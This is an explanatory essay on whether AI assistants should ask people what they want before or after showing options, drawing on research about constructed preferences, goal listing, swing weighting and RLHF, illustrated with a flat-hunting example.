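# Should AI systems ask people what they want before or after showing them the options?

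## What is being elicited, and what counts as showing the options

Preference elicitation is the practice of getting people to express what they want, whether by a question, a rating, a comparison or a choice. Economists do it to put a value on clean air, doctors do it before settling on a treatment, and recommender systems and AI assistants do it routinely. Whoever does it must decide whether to ask people what they want before or after showing them what is available. Decades of research in psychology and economics suggest that people often don't have complete answers in advance, so the order an AI system chooses may partly determine the answer it records.

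A person moving to a new city for work asks an assistant to find a flat. If the assistant starts with a clarifying question (a question about the user's needs that comes before any answer or action), the renter might ask for two rooms, at most £1,200 a month, and at most thirty minutes from the office. The assistant then searches within those limits. If the assistant starts with listings instead, the renter might see a £1,150 flat on a main road, twenty-five minutes from the office; a £1,250 flat on a quiet street, with a balcony and a forty-minute commute; and a large, cheap flat nearly an hour out. The renter may well then ask for something like the second flat but closer to a station, adding quiet and outdoor space to the request and dropping the thirty-minute limit. The first search would have excluded the flat that changed the renter's mind. But the second request depends partly on which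 three flats the assistant happened to pick, and another three might have led the renter to ask for storage or a garden.

### What there is to ask for, and what there is to show

An assistant that asks "What do you want?" may be asking for one of several things. It can ask for objectives, the things a person wants the decision to achieve, such as a short commute or low rent. It can ask for importance weights, which are numbers for how much each objective matters relative to the others, or get similar information by asking how many extra minutes of travel a renter would accept to save £100 a month. Or it can ask the renter to choose among particular flats. None of these can replace the others. A choice depends on both objectives and weights but doesn't reveal either, since a renter who picks the flat with a balcony may have picked it for the balcony, the street or the kitchen. A list of objectives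 doesn't show what to sacrifice when no flat meets them all, and people who list their objectives unaided tend to leave some out.

"Showing the options" can also mean several things. The option space is the set of all alternatives that are feasible for a person, known or unknown, and no renter sees all of it. An assistant can mention a consideration, which is a feature that might matter, without describing a particular flat. For example, it can say that some buildings add a service charge to the rent. It can give a range, such as "two-room flats within an hour of the office cost between £900 and £1,700". Or it can show a menu, which is a handful of actual flats from the option space.

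Showing people a menu also gives them considerations and hints about the range of options, whether or not the assistant intends that. In *Constructed Preferences, Rationality, and Choice Architecture*, McKenzie, Sher and colleagues (2018) reinterpret an experiment by Hsee in which people proposed salaries for two candidates for a programming job that used an invented language. One candidate had better grades, and the other had written many more programs in the language. The candidate with better grades received higher offers when each person saw only one candidate, but the one with more programs received higher offers when people saw both. Nobody can tell from one application whether ten programs in an unknown language is a lot. The second application introduces a competing candidate and also gives people a basis for judging that number, and McKenzie and colleagues think it reasonable for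 people to use that information.

Three things to ask for and three things to show make nine pairings, and there is no reason to expect one order to suit them all. Most renters can state a rent limit before they see anything. It is much harder to give a sensible weight for commuting time against rent without some idea of how much rents and commutes vary. A choice requires a menu, so the only open question in that case is whether the assistant should ask for anything beforehand.

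Saracay, Schmidt and Guestrin (2026), in *Beyond expert users*, tested part of this with 25 people who imagined shopping for a sweater. In each of ten rounds, participants were asked about one feature, such as price, neckline or material, and could answer, ask for examples, or ask for a technical explanation. Every participant asked for help on at least one feature, and 44% used all three responses. Participants went on to state a preference after 85% of requests for examples and 75% of requests for explanations. Apart from gender, no feature fell into the same class for everybody, so the right order seems to depend on the person as well as on the pairing. The sample is small, and any non-empty written answer counted as a preference. The study therefore shows that examples and explanations get people to answer, but not whether they would stand by those answers after buying a sweater.

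Showing people considerations, without a menu of finished products, can lead them to changes they would not have thought to request. *DimSteer* (Mallavarapu and Gu, 2026) describes a writing tool that finds the main ways a language model's drafts vary for a given prompt and turns them into sliders, with a sample of text from each end. In effect, the writer sees a consideration, such as warmth, and its range. Of 16 writers, 15 disagreed that they would have thought to request the same changes in a prompt.

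In *When and How to Ask*, Xia, Zhang and Wang (2026) had 328 people pick the reply they preferred at different stages of conversations with a recommender system. Participants favoured questions about attributes while the user's need was still vague, and concrete items once it was clearer. This is evidence about what people like an assistant to do, which may differ from what gets the answer most faithful to what they want.

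### Stored, discovered or constructed

How the order of asking and showing options should affect people's answers depends on what a preference is. Paul Slovic's *The Construction of Preference* (1995) opens with a story, borrowed from Tversky and Thaler, about three baseball umpires. The first calls pitches as he sees them, and the second calls them as they are. The third says "they ain't nothing till I call them."

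The first two umpires both believe that people have stored preferences and report them. The first thinks values exist in the way a body temperature exists, so a report can misread them. The second thinks people know their values directly, as they know the multiplication table. Standard theories of rational choice assume something close to stored preferences, namely a complete ranking that stays the same however someone describes the options or asks about them. If that is right, renters should end up with the same requests whether the assistant asks them first or shows them flats first, apart from slips and misreadings. A lasting difference in one direction would mean that at least one of the two procedures measures preferences with a bias.

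The economist Charles Plott set out a second possibility in *Rational Individual Behavior in Markets and Social Choice Processes* (1996). His discovered preference hypothesis holds that people have coherent preferences but have to find out what they are through "a process of reflection and practice". Their early answers contain many errors, but the answers settle with enough experience and enough at stake. If this is right, reversing the order should change renters' first answers but matter less over time, until both groups want the same flats. Later answers would therefore deserve more trust than earlier ones. Flat-hunters have difficulty getting the relevant practice, though, because people live in only a few flats and scrolling through listings teaches them much less than living in one.

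The third umpire holds that people often form a preference during the decision, partly from the questions and materials in front of them. Slovic defends this view in *The Construction of Preference*, as do many contributors to the later book of the same title that he edited with Lichtenstein. Bettman, Luce and Payne (1998), in *Constructive Consumer Choice Processes*, argue that because people have limited capacity to process information, they often lack well-defined preferences and build them with whatever strategy the task invites. In that case, the two groups of renters may form lastingly different preferences, since whatever came first has become part of what they want. Neither order can reveal a preference unaffected by the procedure, because none existed beforehand. Payne, Bettman and Schkade (1999), in *Measuring Constructed Preferences*, compare this kind of measurement to architecture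 rather than archaeology and propose a "building code" for it.

The classic evidence for construction comes from bets. On the floor of the Four Queens Casino in Las Vegas, as Slovic recounts, he and Lichtenstein offered gamblers pairs like this one, in chips worth 25 cents:

- Probability bet: 11/12 chance to win 12 chips, 1/12 chance to lose 24
- Dollar bet: 2/12 chance to win 79 chips, 10/12 chance to lose 5

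Gamblers first chose between a probability bet and a dollar bet, each worth 9 chips on average, and later named the lowest price at which they would sell each. They chose the two bets about equally often, but priced the dollar bet higher about 88% of the time. Of those who had chosen the probability bet, 87% priced the dollar bet above it. This is a preference reversal, in which two equivalent ways of asking produce opposite rankings.

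Anyone who sticks to such a pattern can lose money without playing either bet. Suppose a gambler prefers the probability bet but prices it at 8 chips and the dollar bet at 15. An experimenter can sell the gambler the dollar bet for 15, swap it for the preferred probability bet, and buy that back for 8. The experimenter gains 7 chips and can then repeat the cycle. Slovic reports that some people persisted in this pattern and became "money pumps".

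Reversals happen partly because asking for a price in money draws attention to the money at stake, and people start from the 79 chips and adjust downwards too little. When Slovic, Griffin and Tversky replaced some of the cash prizes with prizes such as a week's cinema pass or a dinner for two, the rate of reversals fell from 41% to 24%. In another study, Tversky, Slovic and Kahneman attributed 90% of reversals to the difference between choosing and pricing, and only 10% to circular preferences.

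These gamblers saw full descriptions of every option before they answered anything, yet their answers were still inconsistent. If a renter can rank the same two flats differently when asked for a favourite than when asked for a fair rent, it is hard to see how an assistant could find the renter's "real" trade-off just by choosing whether to ask before or after showing the flats.

In 1979 Plott and David Grether set out to discredit preference reversals, using special incentives and controls for order, among other things, but the reversals persisted. Believers in discovery can reply that other experimenters eventually eliminated them in markets with repetition, feedback and harsh penalties for inconsistency, which is roughly what we would expect if the discovered preference hypothesis were right. But people can also learn to be consistent without learning what they wanted all along, so an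 experiment has to distinguish between the two.

Tufano (2008), in *Are 'True' Preferences Revealed in Repeated Markets?*, tested whether people discover fixed preferences through experience, using a drink of half vinegar and half Lucozade. He assigned 200 people at random to small markets, where over six rounds they named the payment they would need to drink 60 ml of it. The middle bid set the price, and everyone in the market saw it. If people were discovering a fixed dislike, average bids should have stayed similar across markets. They did not differ significantly in the first round, but by the sixth, the market a person was in accounted for 57% of the variation in bids, up from 17%. People had moved their bids towards the prices they saw, even though they had tasted the drink. Sugden (2024), in *Daniel Kahneman and the concept of the true self*, reports that he and his colleagues also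 found violations of standard theory that often persisted after repeated, paid experience. But a vinegar drink is very unfamiliar, while renters choosing a flat already know from years of experience how they feel about noise.

Even where people do discover their preferences through experience, they can stop too early. In *Preference Discovery*, Delaney, Jacobson and Moenig (2019) gave 646 online participants imaginary fruits with preset values, which they could learn by consuming the fruits. Participants' choices flipped mostly in the early rounds and then settled, but they never tried some good fruits because their first guesses about them were too low. Because the experimenters set values for participants to discover, the experiment cannot show that real tastes work this way. It does show that stable answers are weak evidence of complete ones. For example, a renter who has ruled out ground-floor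 flats will say so consistently for years, but may be wrong about whether they would like one.

Few researchers now hold any of the three accounts in its pure form. Simonson, in *Will I Like A "Medium" Pillow?*, accepts that construction often matters but argues that much of the evidence for it reflects people's difficulty in judging absolute values, and that some preferences are inherent. A reply, *Preference construction and preference stability* (2008), finds his notion of inherent preferences unclear and sees no conflict between construction and stability. Weber and Johnson, in *Constructing Preferences from Memory*, take a middle position. They argue that people retrieve a preference by asking themselves a series of questions and recalling the answers. The answers to early questions temporarily block the answers to later ones, so a seller who thinks first of a house's merits will have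 trouble recalling its faults. Asking a renter questions before showing any options can therefore still influence the renter, and the effect of a question can last. In one study they cite, a single question about whether people intended to buy a computer raised purchases by about a third over the following months.

### How value learning works

The same issue arises one level up, when developers train the assistant itself. Value learning means training an AI system on evidence of what people want, and the usual method for language models is reinforcement learning from human feedback. As *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) and *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describe it, developers first fine-tune a model on examples of good responses. The model then writes several responses to the same request, and people compare them. Those comparisons train a second model, the reward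 model, to give each response a score that predicts which one people will prefer. In the standard formula, which *Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference* (2025) sets out, the probability that a person prefers response A to response B, given request x, is

P(A preferred to B | x) = σ(r(x, A) − r(x, B))

where r is the score and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. Equal scores give 50%, and a lead of one point gives about 73%. Finally, developers train the assistant to write responses that score highly, usually with a penalty for straying too far from where it started. In production they go round this loop repeatedly. Some now use AI judges for part of the comparing, and some skip the separate reward model and train on the comparisons directly, two trends that *Reliable and Responsible Foundation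 Models* (2026) charts.

In the terms used for the flat, this procedure shows a menu first and elicits only choices. People compare two or more finished answers, typically without having said what they wanted from an answer, and the system infers objectives and weights from what they pick. The formula also gives each response a score that does not depend on what else was on the menu. This treats the comparison as a measurement of a value that already existed. Kanwal and Tran (2026) object to this approach in *Constructive Alignment*. They argue that most work on alignment treats human preferences as fixed targets to infer and satisfy, when eliciting a preference already influences how it forms.

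## What people leave out when asked for their goals unaided

We can ask people for their objectives instead of inferring them from their comparisons, but how well this works depends on how much of what they want comes to mind at the time. In *Generating Objectives*, Bond, Carlson and Keeney (2008) asked business students to list their objectives for decisions they knew well. On average, the students left out more than half of the objectives they later marked as relevant. Decision analysts, who help people and organisations structure difficult choices, had generally assumed that people who knew the subject could list what mattered to them.

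### Listing and recognising

All three studies followed the same steps. Participants wrote down every objective that mattered to them in a decision, such as choosing an MBA programme. They then ticked the objectives that applied to them on a master list of about thirty. Next, they matched their own entries to the ticked items, and one entry could match several items. Ticked items counted as self-generated if they had a match and as only recognised if they didn't. Finally, participants ranked or rated the importance of the items they had ticked.

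| Decision | Usable participants | Items on master list | Ticked | Self-generated | Only recognised |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Study 1: MBA programme (full-time students) | 62 | 28 | 13.6 | 6.0 | 7.6 |
| Study 2: MBA programme (executive students) | 70 | 31 | 14.3 | 6.6 | 7.7 |
| Study 3: summer internship | 28 | 29 | 14.8 | 6.8 | 7.9 |

Students often left out objectives that were important to them. In Study 1, 10% had not listed the objective they later ranked first, and 71% had missed at least one of their top five. They ranked their objectives straight after the matching, so they might have favoured those they had just recognised as their own. In Study 2, the researchers therefore waited a week before sending students their ten most important objectives to rank. This time, 35% had missed their top objective and 79% had missed at least one of their top five.

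The students in the first two studies had already chosen their programmes, while those in Study 3 were looking for internships at the time. The Study 3 students had a week to think about their objectives, got a reminder partway through, and were encouraged to consult other people. They still missed about as many objectives as the students in the first two studies. On a scale from 1 to 9, they rated the objectives they had missed 6.8 in importance on average, against 7.4 for the ones they had generated.

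Keeney had seen something similar as a consultant. In 1995 he began interviewing twelve executives about what Seagate Software, recently formed from about a dozen acquisitions, should aim for. He prompted them about customers, shareholders and employees, then sent each a written list to correct. The combined list had 39 specific objectives, of which the average executive had named 14, or 36%. This comparison is less rigorous than the experiments, because the executives endorsed the combined list as a group and nobody recorded which objectives each would have chosen individually.

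### Would people tick anything?

People are likely to tick many items on a list of thirty sensible objectives. The internship list included "is challenging", "is enjoyable to do" and "allows me to meet interesting people", and few students would want to say that any of those didn't matter to them. Perhaps the students had already listed what they really cared about, then ticked extra items to look thorough.

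Bond and colleagues point out that the answers were anonymous, and that people would have little reason to rate an objective highly if they had ticked it only for show. They also planted a bogus objective, "allows me to mentor other employees", among the items that the internship students rated. No student had mentioned it, and its average rating was only 2.9. This shows that the students were reading the items and willing to mark down a plausible one. But the bogus objective wasn't on the master list, so nobody could tick it. The researchers could have tested directly whether people tick items for show by hiding several bogus ones on the master list and counting the ticks.

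The researchers also used a baseline, "helps me improve my communication skills", which only five students had ticked. It averaged 4.7, about two points below the omitted objectives. That gap is less impressive than it looks, because most students had already left the baseline item unticked.

The high ratings suggest that the students didn't tick most of the omitted objectives carelessly, but don't show that the students cared about these objectives before reading the list. A student who ticks "provides flexibility for personal interests during the summer" may be recalling an old wish or forming a new one, and the procedure doesn't show which.

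It seems safe to conclude that people miss many of their goals, but the figure of half also depends on the list. Students ticked about half the items in each study, so a longer list, or one that divided the same concerns more finely, would probably have produced more ticks and a larger shortfall. The internship list had separate entries for improving a CV, becoming more attractive to employers and working at a well-known company. On the other hand, students were generous in matching their own entries to the list. One counted "has a multicultural and multidisciplinary group of coworkers" as a match for meeting senior managers, which made that student's own list look more complete than it was.

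Bond and colleagues acknowledge that the studies also didn't test whether the omissions lead to worse decisions. A renter who forgets to mention storage may still notice at a viewing that there isn't any.

These results show that people recognise objectives they failed to recall. They aren't by themselves a reason to show people options first, because the master list contained considerations, such as location and the availability of electives, and no actual schools or internships. A handful of real alternatives might prompt the same objectives, or only the ones on which those alternatives differ.

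Some evidence suggests that people don't list more goals after going through a set of options. In a follow-up study, *Improving the Generation of Decision Objectives* (Bond, Carlson and Keeney, 2010) compared 141 students who had already chosen an internship with 154 who were still choosing. Those who had chosen listed 6.2 objectives on average and the others 6.6, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Options might still help while people are looking at them, but this comparison did not test that.

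### What helps people remember more

The follow-up was mainly about why people miss objectives and what to do about it. The researchers first had 94 students list their objectives for buying a poster, then showed them a list of 36 and asked why they had missed some. Of the 78 who gave a usable explanation, 49% said in some form that their thinking had been too narrow, and 36% that they hadn't thought hard enough. One wrote that they "got too focused and closed [their] mind around only a few things".

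When the researchers sorted the master lists from the earlier data into four categories, people tended to have listed several objectives from one category and almost none from another. Students in the first MBA study listed 2.6 objectives in their best-covered category and 0.6 in their worst-covered one. If the omissions had been spread evenly, those figures would have been 1.8 and 1.4. Part of this gap is an artefact, because each person's best category was picked out afterwards and would look better covered than the others even if recall were random.

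Bond and colleagues then tried three remedies. The most natural one, giving a few examples, did not work. In an experiment with usable data from 158 participants choosing an MBA programme, some saw four sample objectives before writing their own: school reputation, core marketing quality, school ranking and faculty reputation. Adjusted for the four supplied objectives, their lists averaged 10.5 objectives, not reliably more than the 9.2 that people listed without help. They then recognised 10.8 missed objectives on the master list, compared with 7.9 for the unaided group. Memory researchers call this effect part-list cueing, in which seeing some items from a set makes the others harder to recall. Three of the four examples also concerned a school's standing, which may have kept people thinking about prestige. An assistant that asks "What matters to you, for example a balcony or a short commute?"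 may likewise fail to help people list more of their goals.

Giving people category headings had mixed results. People who wrote under headings such as "professional benefits" and "personal costs" listed 12.7 objectives on average, but they later recognised 7.9 they had missed, the same number as people without headings. They seem to have described the same concerns in more detail. Headings looked more useful when people received them after making a first list. Twenty doctoral students choosing a dissertation topic listed an average of 7.3 objectives unaided, then added 4.5 when given headings, and they rated the additions almost as highly as the originals (7.3 against 7.7). But this study had no group that got a second try without headings, so the second try itself may explain some of the additions.

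In the last experiment, 295 students listed an average of 6.4 objectives for an internship. The researchers then randomly assigned them to different requests for more objectives.

| Request | Average number added |
|---|---|
| Review the list and add anything missing | 0.55 |
| Warning that people usually list under half, then add any more | 2.77 |
| Same warning, add at least three | 3.08 |
| Same warning, add at least six | 3.90 |
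| Same warning, add at least nine | 4.87 |
| Same warning, with four category headings | 3.56 |

Only 20% of the students who got the plain request added anything. The warning accounted for most of the improvement, and adding headings to it produced no reliable further gain. Students given higher targets listed more objectives, and students rated the additions as highly as their first entries. Those ratings are weaker evidence than they seem, because the warning had already told students that the objectives people miss are just as important. Still, an assistant could easily replace "Anything else?", which is close to the plain request, with something closer to the requests that worked, such as telling a renter that most people miss about half of what matters to them and asking for five more things.

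People may need more help than this outside a business school. In *Enhancing the elicitation of diverse decision objectives for public planning*, Haag, Zürcher and Lienert (2019) worked with 71 stakeholders in five real decisions about wastewater infrastructure in Switzerland. Participants listed an average of 3.3 objectives in simple brainstorming. Neither category cues nor an exercise in taking other people's perspectives helped substantially, but a master list raised the average to 12 objectives and the number of categories they covered from 2.9 to 5.3. Some of that increase probably reflects the easier task, since ticking an item takes much less effort than thinking of one. Five to nine people were enough to produce the 30 to 38 distinct objectives in each case, which suggests that an assistant could build a good master list for flat-hunting from the answers of a modest number of earlier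 renters.

Bond and colleagues advise people to write their own objectives first, then push themselves for more, and consult a prepared list only at the end. The result with sample objectives gives some support to that order. But everyone in their experiments wrote a list before seeing the master list, so they never compared the two orders. Someone who read the master list first might tick the same items, but might also forget a personal objective that the researchers hadn't thought of.

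### Why Keeney puts objectives before alternatives

Keeney's interest in objectives comes from a method he calls value-focused thinking, in which people work out what they want to achieve before they identify alternatives. In *Creativity in Decision Making with Value-Focused Thinking*, an article for MIT Sloan Management Review, he argues that people usually do the reverse. They wait for a problem, gather the alternatives already available, and only then look for criteria to choose among them. He considers this backwards because alternatives matter only as means to what people value, and starting with them limits thinking to those alternatives. His example is air pollution standards, whose developers had usually compared alternatives by the concentration of pollutants. Asking those affected what they cared about would have brought up health, visibility and jobs.

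The example also illustrates Keeney's distinction between fundamental and means objectives. A person wants a fundamental objective, such as good health, for its own sake in a given decision. A means objective, such as lower pollutant concentrations, matters because it helps to achieve another objective. For a renter, being near a station is often a means to a short journey, so an assistant that asks why the station matters may learn that a flat on a fast bus route would do just as well.

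León tested the order of thinking in *Value-Focused Thinking versus Alternative-Focused Thinking* (1999). Two groups, with fourteen independent assessments in each, worked on the same decision problem. One group stated objectives before possible solutions, and the other did the reverse. Selart and Johansen (2011) report in *Understanding the Role of Value-Focused Thinking in Idea Management* that starting with objectives led people to cover more aspects of the problem. They also credit this approach with more numerous and more varied alternatives. León's study addresses the question of order more directly than the master-list studies do. But the people who began with solutions had to invent them, so we can't tell from this comparison what happens when an assistant supplies well-chosen options.

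Selart and Johansen ran their own test and got partly the opposite result. They asked 65 human resources employees of a large Swedish organisation for ways to save 20,000 kronor. Those given a set of objectives with the task produced about 12 ideas each, while those given none produced about 17. The ideas from the group with objectives scored higher for innovativeness, at 4.38 against 3.42 out of 5, but they included "increase planning" and "focus on creativity and enthusiasm", and it is not obvious how either would save money. The objectives also came from someone else, whereas Keeney's method depends on people thinking through their own.

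*Creating More and Better Alternatives for Decisions Using Objectives* (Siebert and Keeney, 2015) reports five studies of personally important decisions, which found that people overlook alternatives much as they overlook objectives. Where the full set of good alternatives wasn't obvious, people identified less than half of theirs, and the ones they missed were as good on average as the ones they thought of. In four of the studies, using objectives as prompts increased both the number and the quality of the alternatives people created. For example, a renter prompted with the objective "spend less time travelling" might think of working from home twice a week, an option that a search of flats wouldn't show.

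This gives an assistant a reason to ask about objectives early, even if the answers are incomplete, because the answers can widen the search as well as narrow it. If the assistant treats "thirty minutes from the office" as a filter, it rules out options, but if it asks why the person wants to be that close, it may find more. Keeney thinks it useful to go back and forth between values and alternatives rather than finish one list before starting the other, and Bond and colleagues suggest using the pros and cons of particular alternatives to bring out further objectives.

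### Letting a language model suggest the objectives

Someone had to compile each master list by hand, and most personal decisions don't have one. A language model can write a list for any decision in seconds. In *ChatGPT vs. Experts*, Simon and Siebert compared such lists with six sets of objectives published by decision analysts on subjects such as cybersecurity, military energy use and drug development. They scored the model's sets from 1 to 7 on nine properties and had analysts who had written the original papers check the scores.

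Most of the objectives were reasonable individually, with median scores of 6.25 for being understandable and 5 for being measurable, but the sets were poor, with medians of 2.75 for completeness and 2 for conciseness. The model usually produced twenty objectives, many of them overlapping means objectives, even when the instructions ruled those out. For the evacuation of large buildings, it missed the risks to rescuers and the effects on friends and relatives. Keeney, whose work was the benchmark in that case, still said that both of the model's lists were "better than most individuals could create".

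The scores come from GPT-4o Mini, a small model that newer ones have overtaken, so they are little evidence of what current models can do. Better prompts helped even this model in two cases that Simon and Siebert examined further. Given guidance on how to think of objectives and an expert's critique of its first attempt, the model cut its sets to six objectives and scored much higher for avoiding redundancy. Completeness rose in one case and fell slightly in the other. Simon and Siebert recommend that people brainstorm before consulting the model, to avoid anchoring on its suggestions.

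They also explain that they avoided personal decisions because preferences differ so much between individuals that there is no credible reference list to score against. Better models won't remove that difficulty, because even a model that could list everything renters have ever cared about would still need each renter to say which items apply.

Generic lists can miss the details that decide a particular case. *CritLens* (Wu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool in which a language model proposes criteria for a purchase and then shows users which product reviews those criteria don't cover. In the paper's case studies, the model's first criteria covered less than 60% of the review evidence. Many of the uncovered comments may be irrelevant to a particular buyer, but the gap matters when one of them is decisive. In one example, a procurement officer reads that a printer's driver broke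 after a macOS update and realises that compatibility is essential. A master list of general considerations might not have prompted that objective, which came from a fact about one product. The example is only an illustration, though, and the paper's user study had only eight participants.

Suggesting objectives to people is also different from writing them on their behalf. In *Optimized but Unowned* (Chi, Rietsche and colleagues, 2026), 470 people reflected on the past year and then either wrote three personal goals or received three that a language model had drafted from their reflections. The model's goals were far better formed by the usual criteria, such as being specific and measurable. But people felt less ownership of them and considered them less important, and after two weeks 46.6% had acted on at least two, compared with 72.8% of those who wrote their own. The model had each person's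 reflections, so missing information is unlikely to explain the whole difference. A renter who ticks items on a list has more control than the people who were given goals, and choosing a flat takes less sustained motivation than changing a habit. Even so, if an assistant turns a few remarks into a polished brief, the renter may quickly agree to objectives they don't much care about.

Discussing goals with a model can also change them. *Deflecting the Value Compass* (2026) describes an experiment in which people faced a dilemma between personal advancement and commitments to someone close. Some participants discussed the dilemma for up to ten minutes with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, while a control group read a fixed set of considerations drawn from the same three models. The conversations temporarily shifted people's reported priorities towards more personal concerns. Because the control group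 also read AI-written considerations, the comparison isolates the effect of conversation but does not measure how much a list alone can shift what people say they value.

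## Why priorities depend on the range of options

Once a renter has listed some objectives, an assistant still needs to know how much weight to give each one. It could ask straight away whether rent or commuting time matters more, but decision analysts have argued since the 1970s that this question has no definite answer until the renter knows how much rents and commutes vary.

### What a weight measures

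The usual way to combine several objectives is the additive value model, which Parnell and Trainor (2009), in *Using the Swing Weight Matrix to Weight Multiple Objectives*, set out as follows:

V(x) = Σ wᵢ vᵢ(xᵢ)

Here x is an option, such as a flat, and xᵢ is its level on objective i, such as a rent of £900. The function vᵢ converts that level to a value from 0 (the worst available) to 1 (the best). The importance weights wᵢ add up to 1, so the total V(x) is a weighted average of these values. The model assumes that the value of one feature doesn't depend on the others. This is false if, for example, a balcony is worth much less on a noisy road.

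Moving an objective from its worst level to its best raises vᵢ from 0 to 1, which adds wᵢ to the total. A weight therefore measures the value of that move, or swing, compared with the swings on the other objectives. If the worst or best level changes, the same weight describes a different swing.

Suppose a renter says that commuting counts twice as much as rent, which gives commuting a weight of 2/3 and rent a weight of 1/3. Flat A costs £900 a month and has a 40-minute commute. Flat B costs £1,400 a month and has a 30-minute commute. The table shows the scores for both flats using the same weights over two different ranges, assuming value changes steadily along each range.

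| Range | Score of flat A | Score of flat B |
|---|---|---|
| Only these two flats: £900 to £1,400, 30 to 40 minutes | 0.33 | 0.67 |
| Wider market: £600 to £1,800, 10 to 70 minutes | 0.58 | 0.56 |

Over the narrow range, flat A has the best rent and the worst commute, so it scores 1/3. Over the wide range, its rent is three-quarters of the way from worst to best and its commute is halfway, so it scores 1/3 × 0.75 + 2/3 × 0.5, or 0.58. The renter has said the same thing in both cases, but the model now picks the other flat.

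The reason is easier to see in pounds. Over the narrow range, "twice as much" means that saving 10 minutes is worth twice as much as saving £500, so each minute is worth £100 a month. Over the wide range, saving 60 minutes is worth twice as much as saving £1,200, so each minute is worth £40 a month. Flat B costs £50 a month for each minute it saves, which is a good deal if a minute is worth £100 but not if it is worth £40. A renter who values a minute at £40 a month should say that commuting counts twice as much as rent over the wide range, but only 0.8 times as much over the narrow one.

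Parnell and Trainor conclude that asking people to compare the importance of two objectives without mentioning ranges is "an inadequately defined question". Ward Edwards, who had developed a popular method that asked for weights in this way, later wrote with Hutton Barron that ignoring ranges made the method "not intellectually acceptable". British government guidance, *Use of Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis in options appraisal of economic cases* (2024), gives the example of choosing a family car. Most buyers would call safety highly important, but if all the cars they are considering are about equally safe, safety should have little weight in their choice.

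### Swing weighting

The standard remedy is swing weighting, which builds the ranges into the question. An assistant could do it like this:

1. It tells the renter the ranges: rents from £600 to £1,800, commutes from 10 to 70 minutes, and floor areas from 35 to 65 square metres.
2. It asks the renter to imagine a flat with the worst level of everything, at £1,800, 70 minutes away and 35 square metres.
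3. It asks which one of these the renter would most like to move to its best level. Suppose the renter picks the commute. That swing gets 100 points.
4. It asks how much each of the other swings is worth compared with that one. Suppose the renter gives 80 points to the swing in rent and 20 to the swing in floor area.
5. It divides each figure by the total of 200, giving weights of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1.

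The assistant can check the answers by converting them back into a trade-off. These weights imply that cutting the journey by a minute is worth £25 a month, so the assistant can ask whether the renter would pay £250 more a month to cut it by ten minutes. If not, the renter can revise the points. The imagined worst flat doesn't have to exist, and the renter can do all of this before seeing any listings.

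The check is worthwhile because modest changes in weights can alter the result. In the government guidance's worked example, raising one criterion's weight from 50% to 60% and lowering two others by 5 percentage points each swaps the top two of four options.

It can also be hard to get people to use swing weighting. Parnell and Trainor, who taught it at West Point, found that students said they understood swing weights but went back to rating importance when they thought they understood the measures.

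### Whether people adjust their weights

If people gave weights the meaning they have in the model, they would lower an objective's weight whenever its range shrank and the other ranges stayed the same. Von Nitzsch and Weber (1993), in *The Effect of Attribute Ranges on Weights in Multiattribute Utility Measurements*, found that people adjust weights too little. Their index of adjustment equals 1 if people adjust as much as the model requires and 0 if they don't adjust at all. According to a review by Monat (2009), in *The benefits of global scaling in multi-criteria decision analysis*, the index ranged from 0.17 to 0.75, with a mean of 0.34.

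The wording of the question makes a large difference. Fischer (1995), in *Range Sensitivity of Attribute Weights in Multiattribute Value Models*, compared three methods in two experiments. The index was 0.12 when people rated importance directly, 0.62 with swing weighting, and between 0.63 and 0.78 when people made explicit trade-offs, such as how much extra rent they would pay for a shorter journey. Fischer's explanation is that people consider ranges more when a question makes them compare specific differences in value across objectives. A later experiment, *An investigation of the range sensitivity of attribute weight*, also found direct ratings significantly less sensitive than swing weights and trade-offs. Trade-off questions may have their own bias, since Fischer's participants gave their most important objective more weight when answering them than when using either of the other methods.

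Researchers haven't settled why people adjust so little. Monat's review describes six experiments by Beattie and Baron, and in five of them ranges had no effect on weights. The exception used invented scales of leadership and interpersonal skill, which participants couldn't relate to anything they knew. Beattie and Baron suggested that people may have "true" weights that stay the same across contexts. But when Goldstein asked graduate students to judge apartments, they changed their weights as the range of rents widened or narrowed.

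Adjusting the weights too little can lead to poor choices. In one of Monat's examples, a car buyer gives price 70% of the weight and then chooses among three cars whose prices differ by at most $200. The most expensive is better than the cheapest on fuel economy, performance and style. If the buyer adjusts the weights only as far as an index of 0.62, the figure Fischer found for swing weighting, the cheapest car still wins by 5.07 to 4.94. Monat designed the example to make the method fail, and accepts that adjusting too little makes no difference in many decisions.

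Monat proposes letting people rate importance in the ordinary way, but on a scale fixed to a range they supply. In one experiment, 42 graduate students and university staff named a price they would consider very poor for a family car and one they would consider excellent. Those prices became 0 and 10 on the scale, whatever the prices of the cars on offer. Two-thirds of the participants preferred this method to swing weighting, and its rankings agreed more often with what Monat thought was the right answer. The right answer isn't always obvious, though. Monat counted ranking a Cavalier above a Saturn as a mistake, even though the Cavalier was $100 cheaper and only slightly worse on fuel economy and style.

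The prices people named are more informative than the rankings. People's "very poor" prices ranged from $22,000 to $60,000, and their "excellent" prices from $10,000 to $22,000. Two buyers who both say that price matters twice as much as fuel economy could therefore mean very different trade-offs, and an assistant that asks only about importance can't distinguish them. Asking people for their own range would help if they knew the market, but a renter who has just arrived from a cheaper city may think £900 is a terrible rent when it is one of the lowest available. Von Nitzsch and Weber also found that weights based on people's intuitive ranges were no better than weights given over other ranges, although Monat objects that they never asked people for the end points of their intuitive ranges.

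### One option or two

People need to know the range of options even to judge a single one. Hsee (1996), in *The Evaluability Hypothesis*, asked 116 students to imagine they were studying music and wanted to spend $10 to $50 on a second-hand music dictionary.

| | Dictionary A | Dictionary B |
|---|---|---|
| Entries | 10,000 | 20,000 |
| Condition | Like new | Torn cover, otherwise like new |

Some students saw both dictionaries and said what they would pay for each, which Hsee calls joint evaluation. They offered more for B. Others saw only one dictionary, which is separate evaluation, and those who saw A offered more than those who saw B. The preference for A in separate evaluation was weak (t = 1.69, p = 0.1), but the preference for B in joint evaluation was strong (t = 7.11), and so was the reversal between the two conditions (t = 4.56, p < 0.001).

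Hsee explains this result, like the salary offers to the two programmers, with the evaluability hypothesis, the idea that some features are hard to judge in isolation. People judge a dictionary mainly by its cover when they see only one, and give more weight to the number of entries when they see both.

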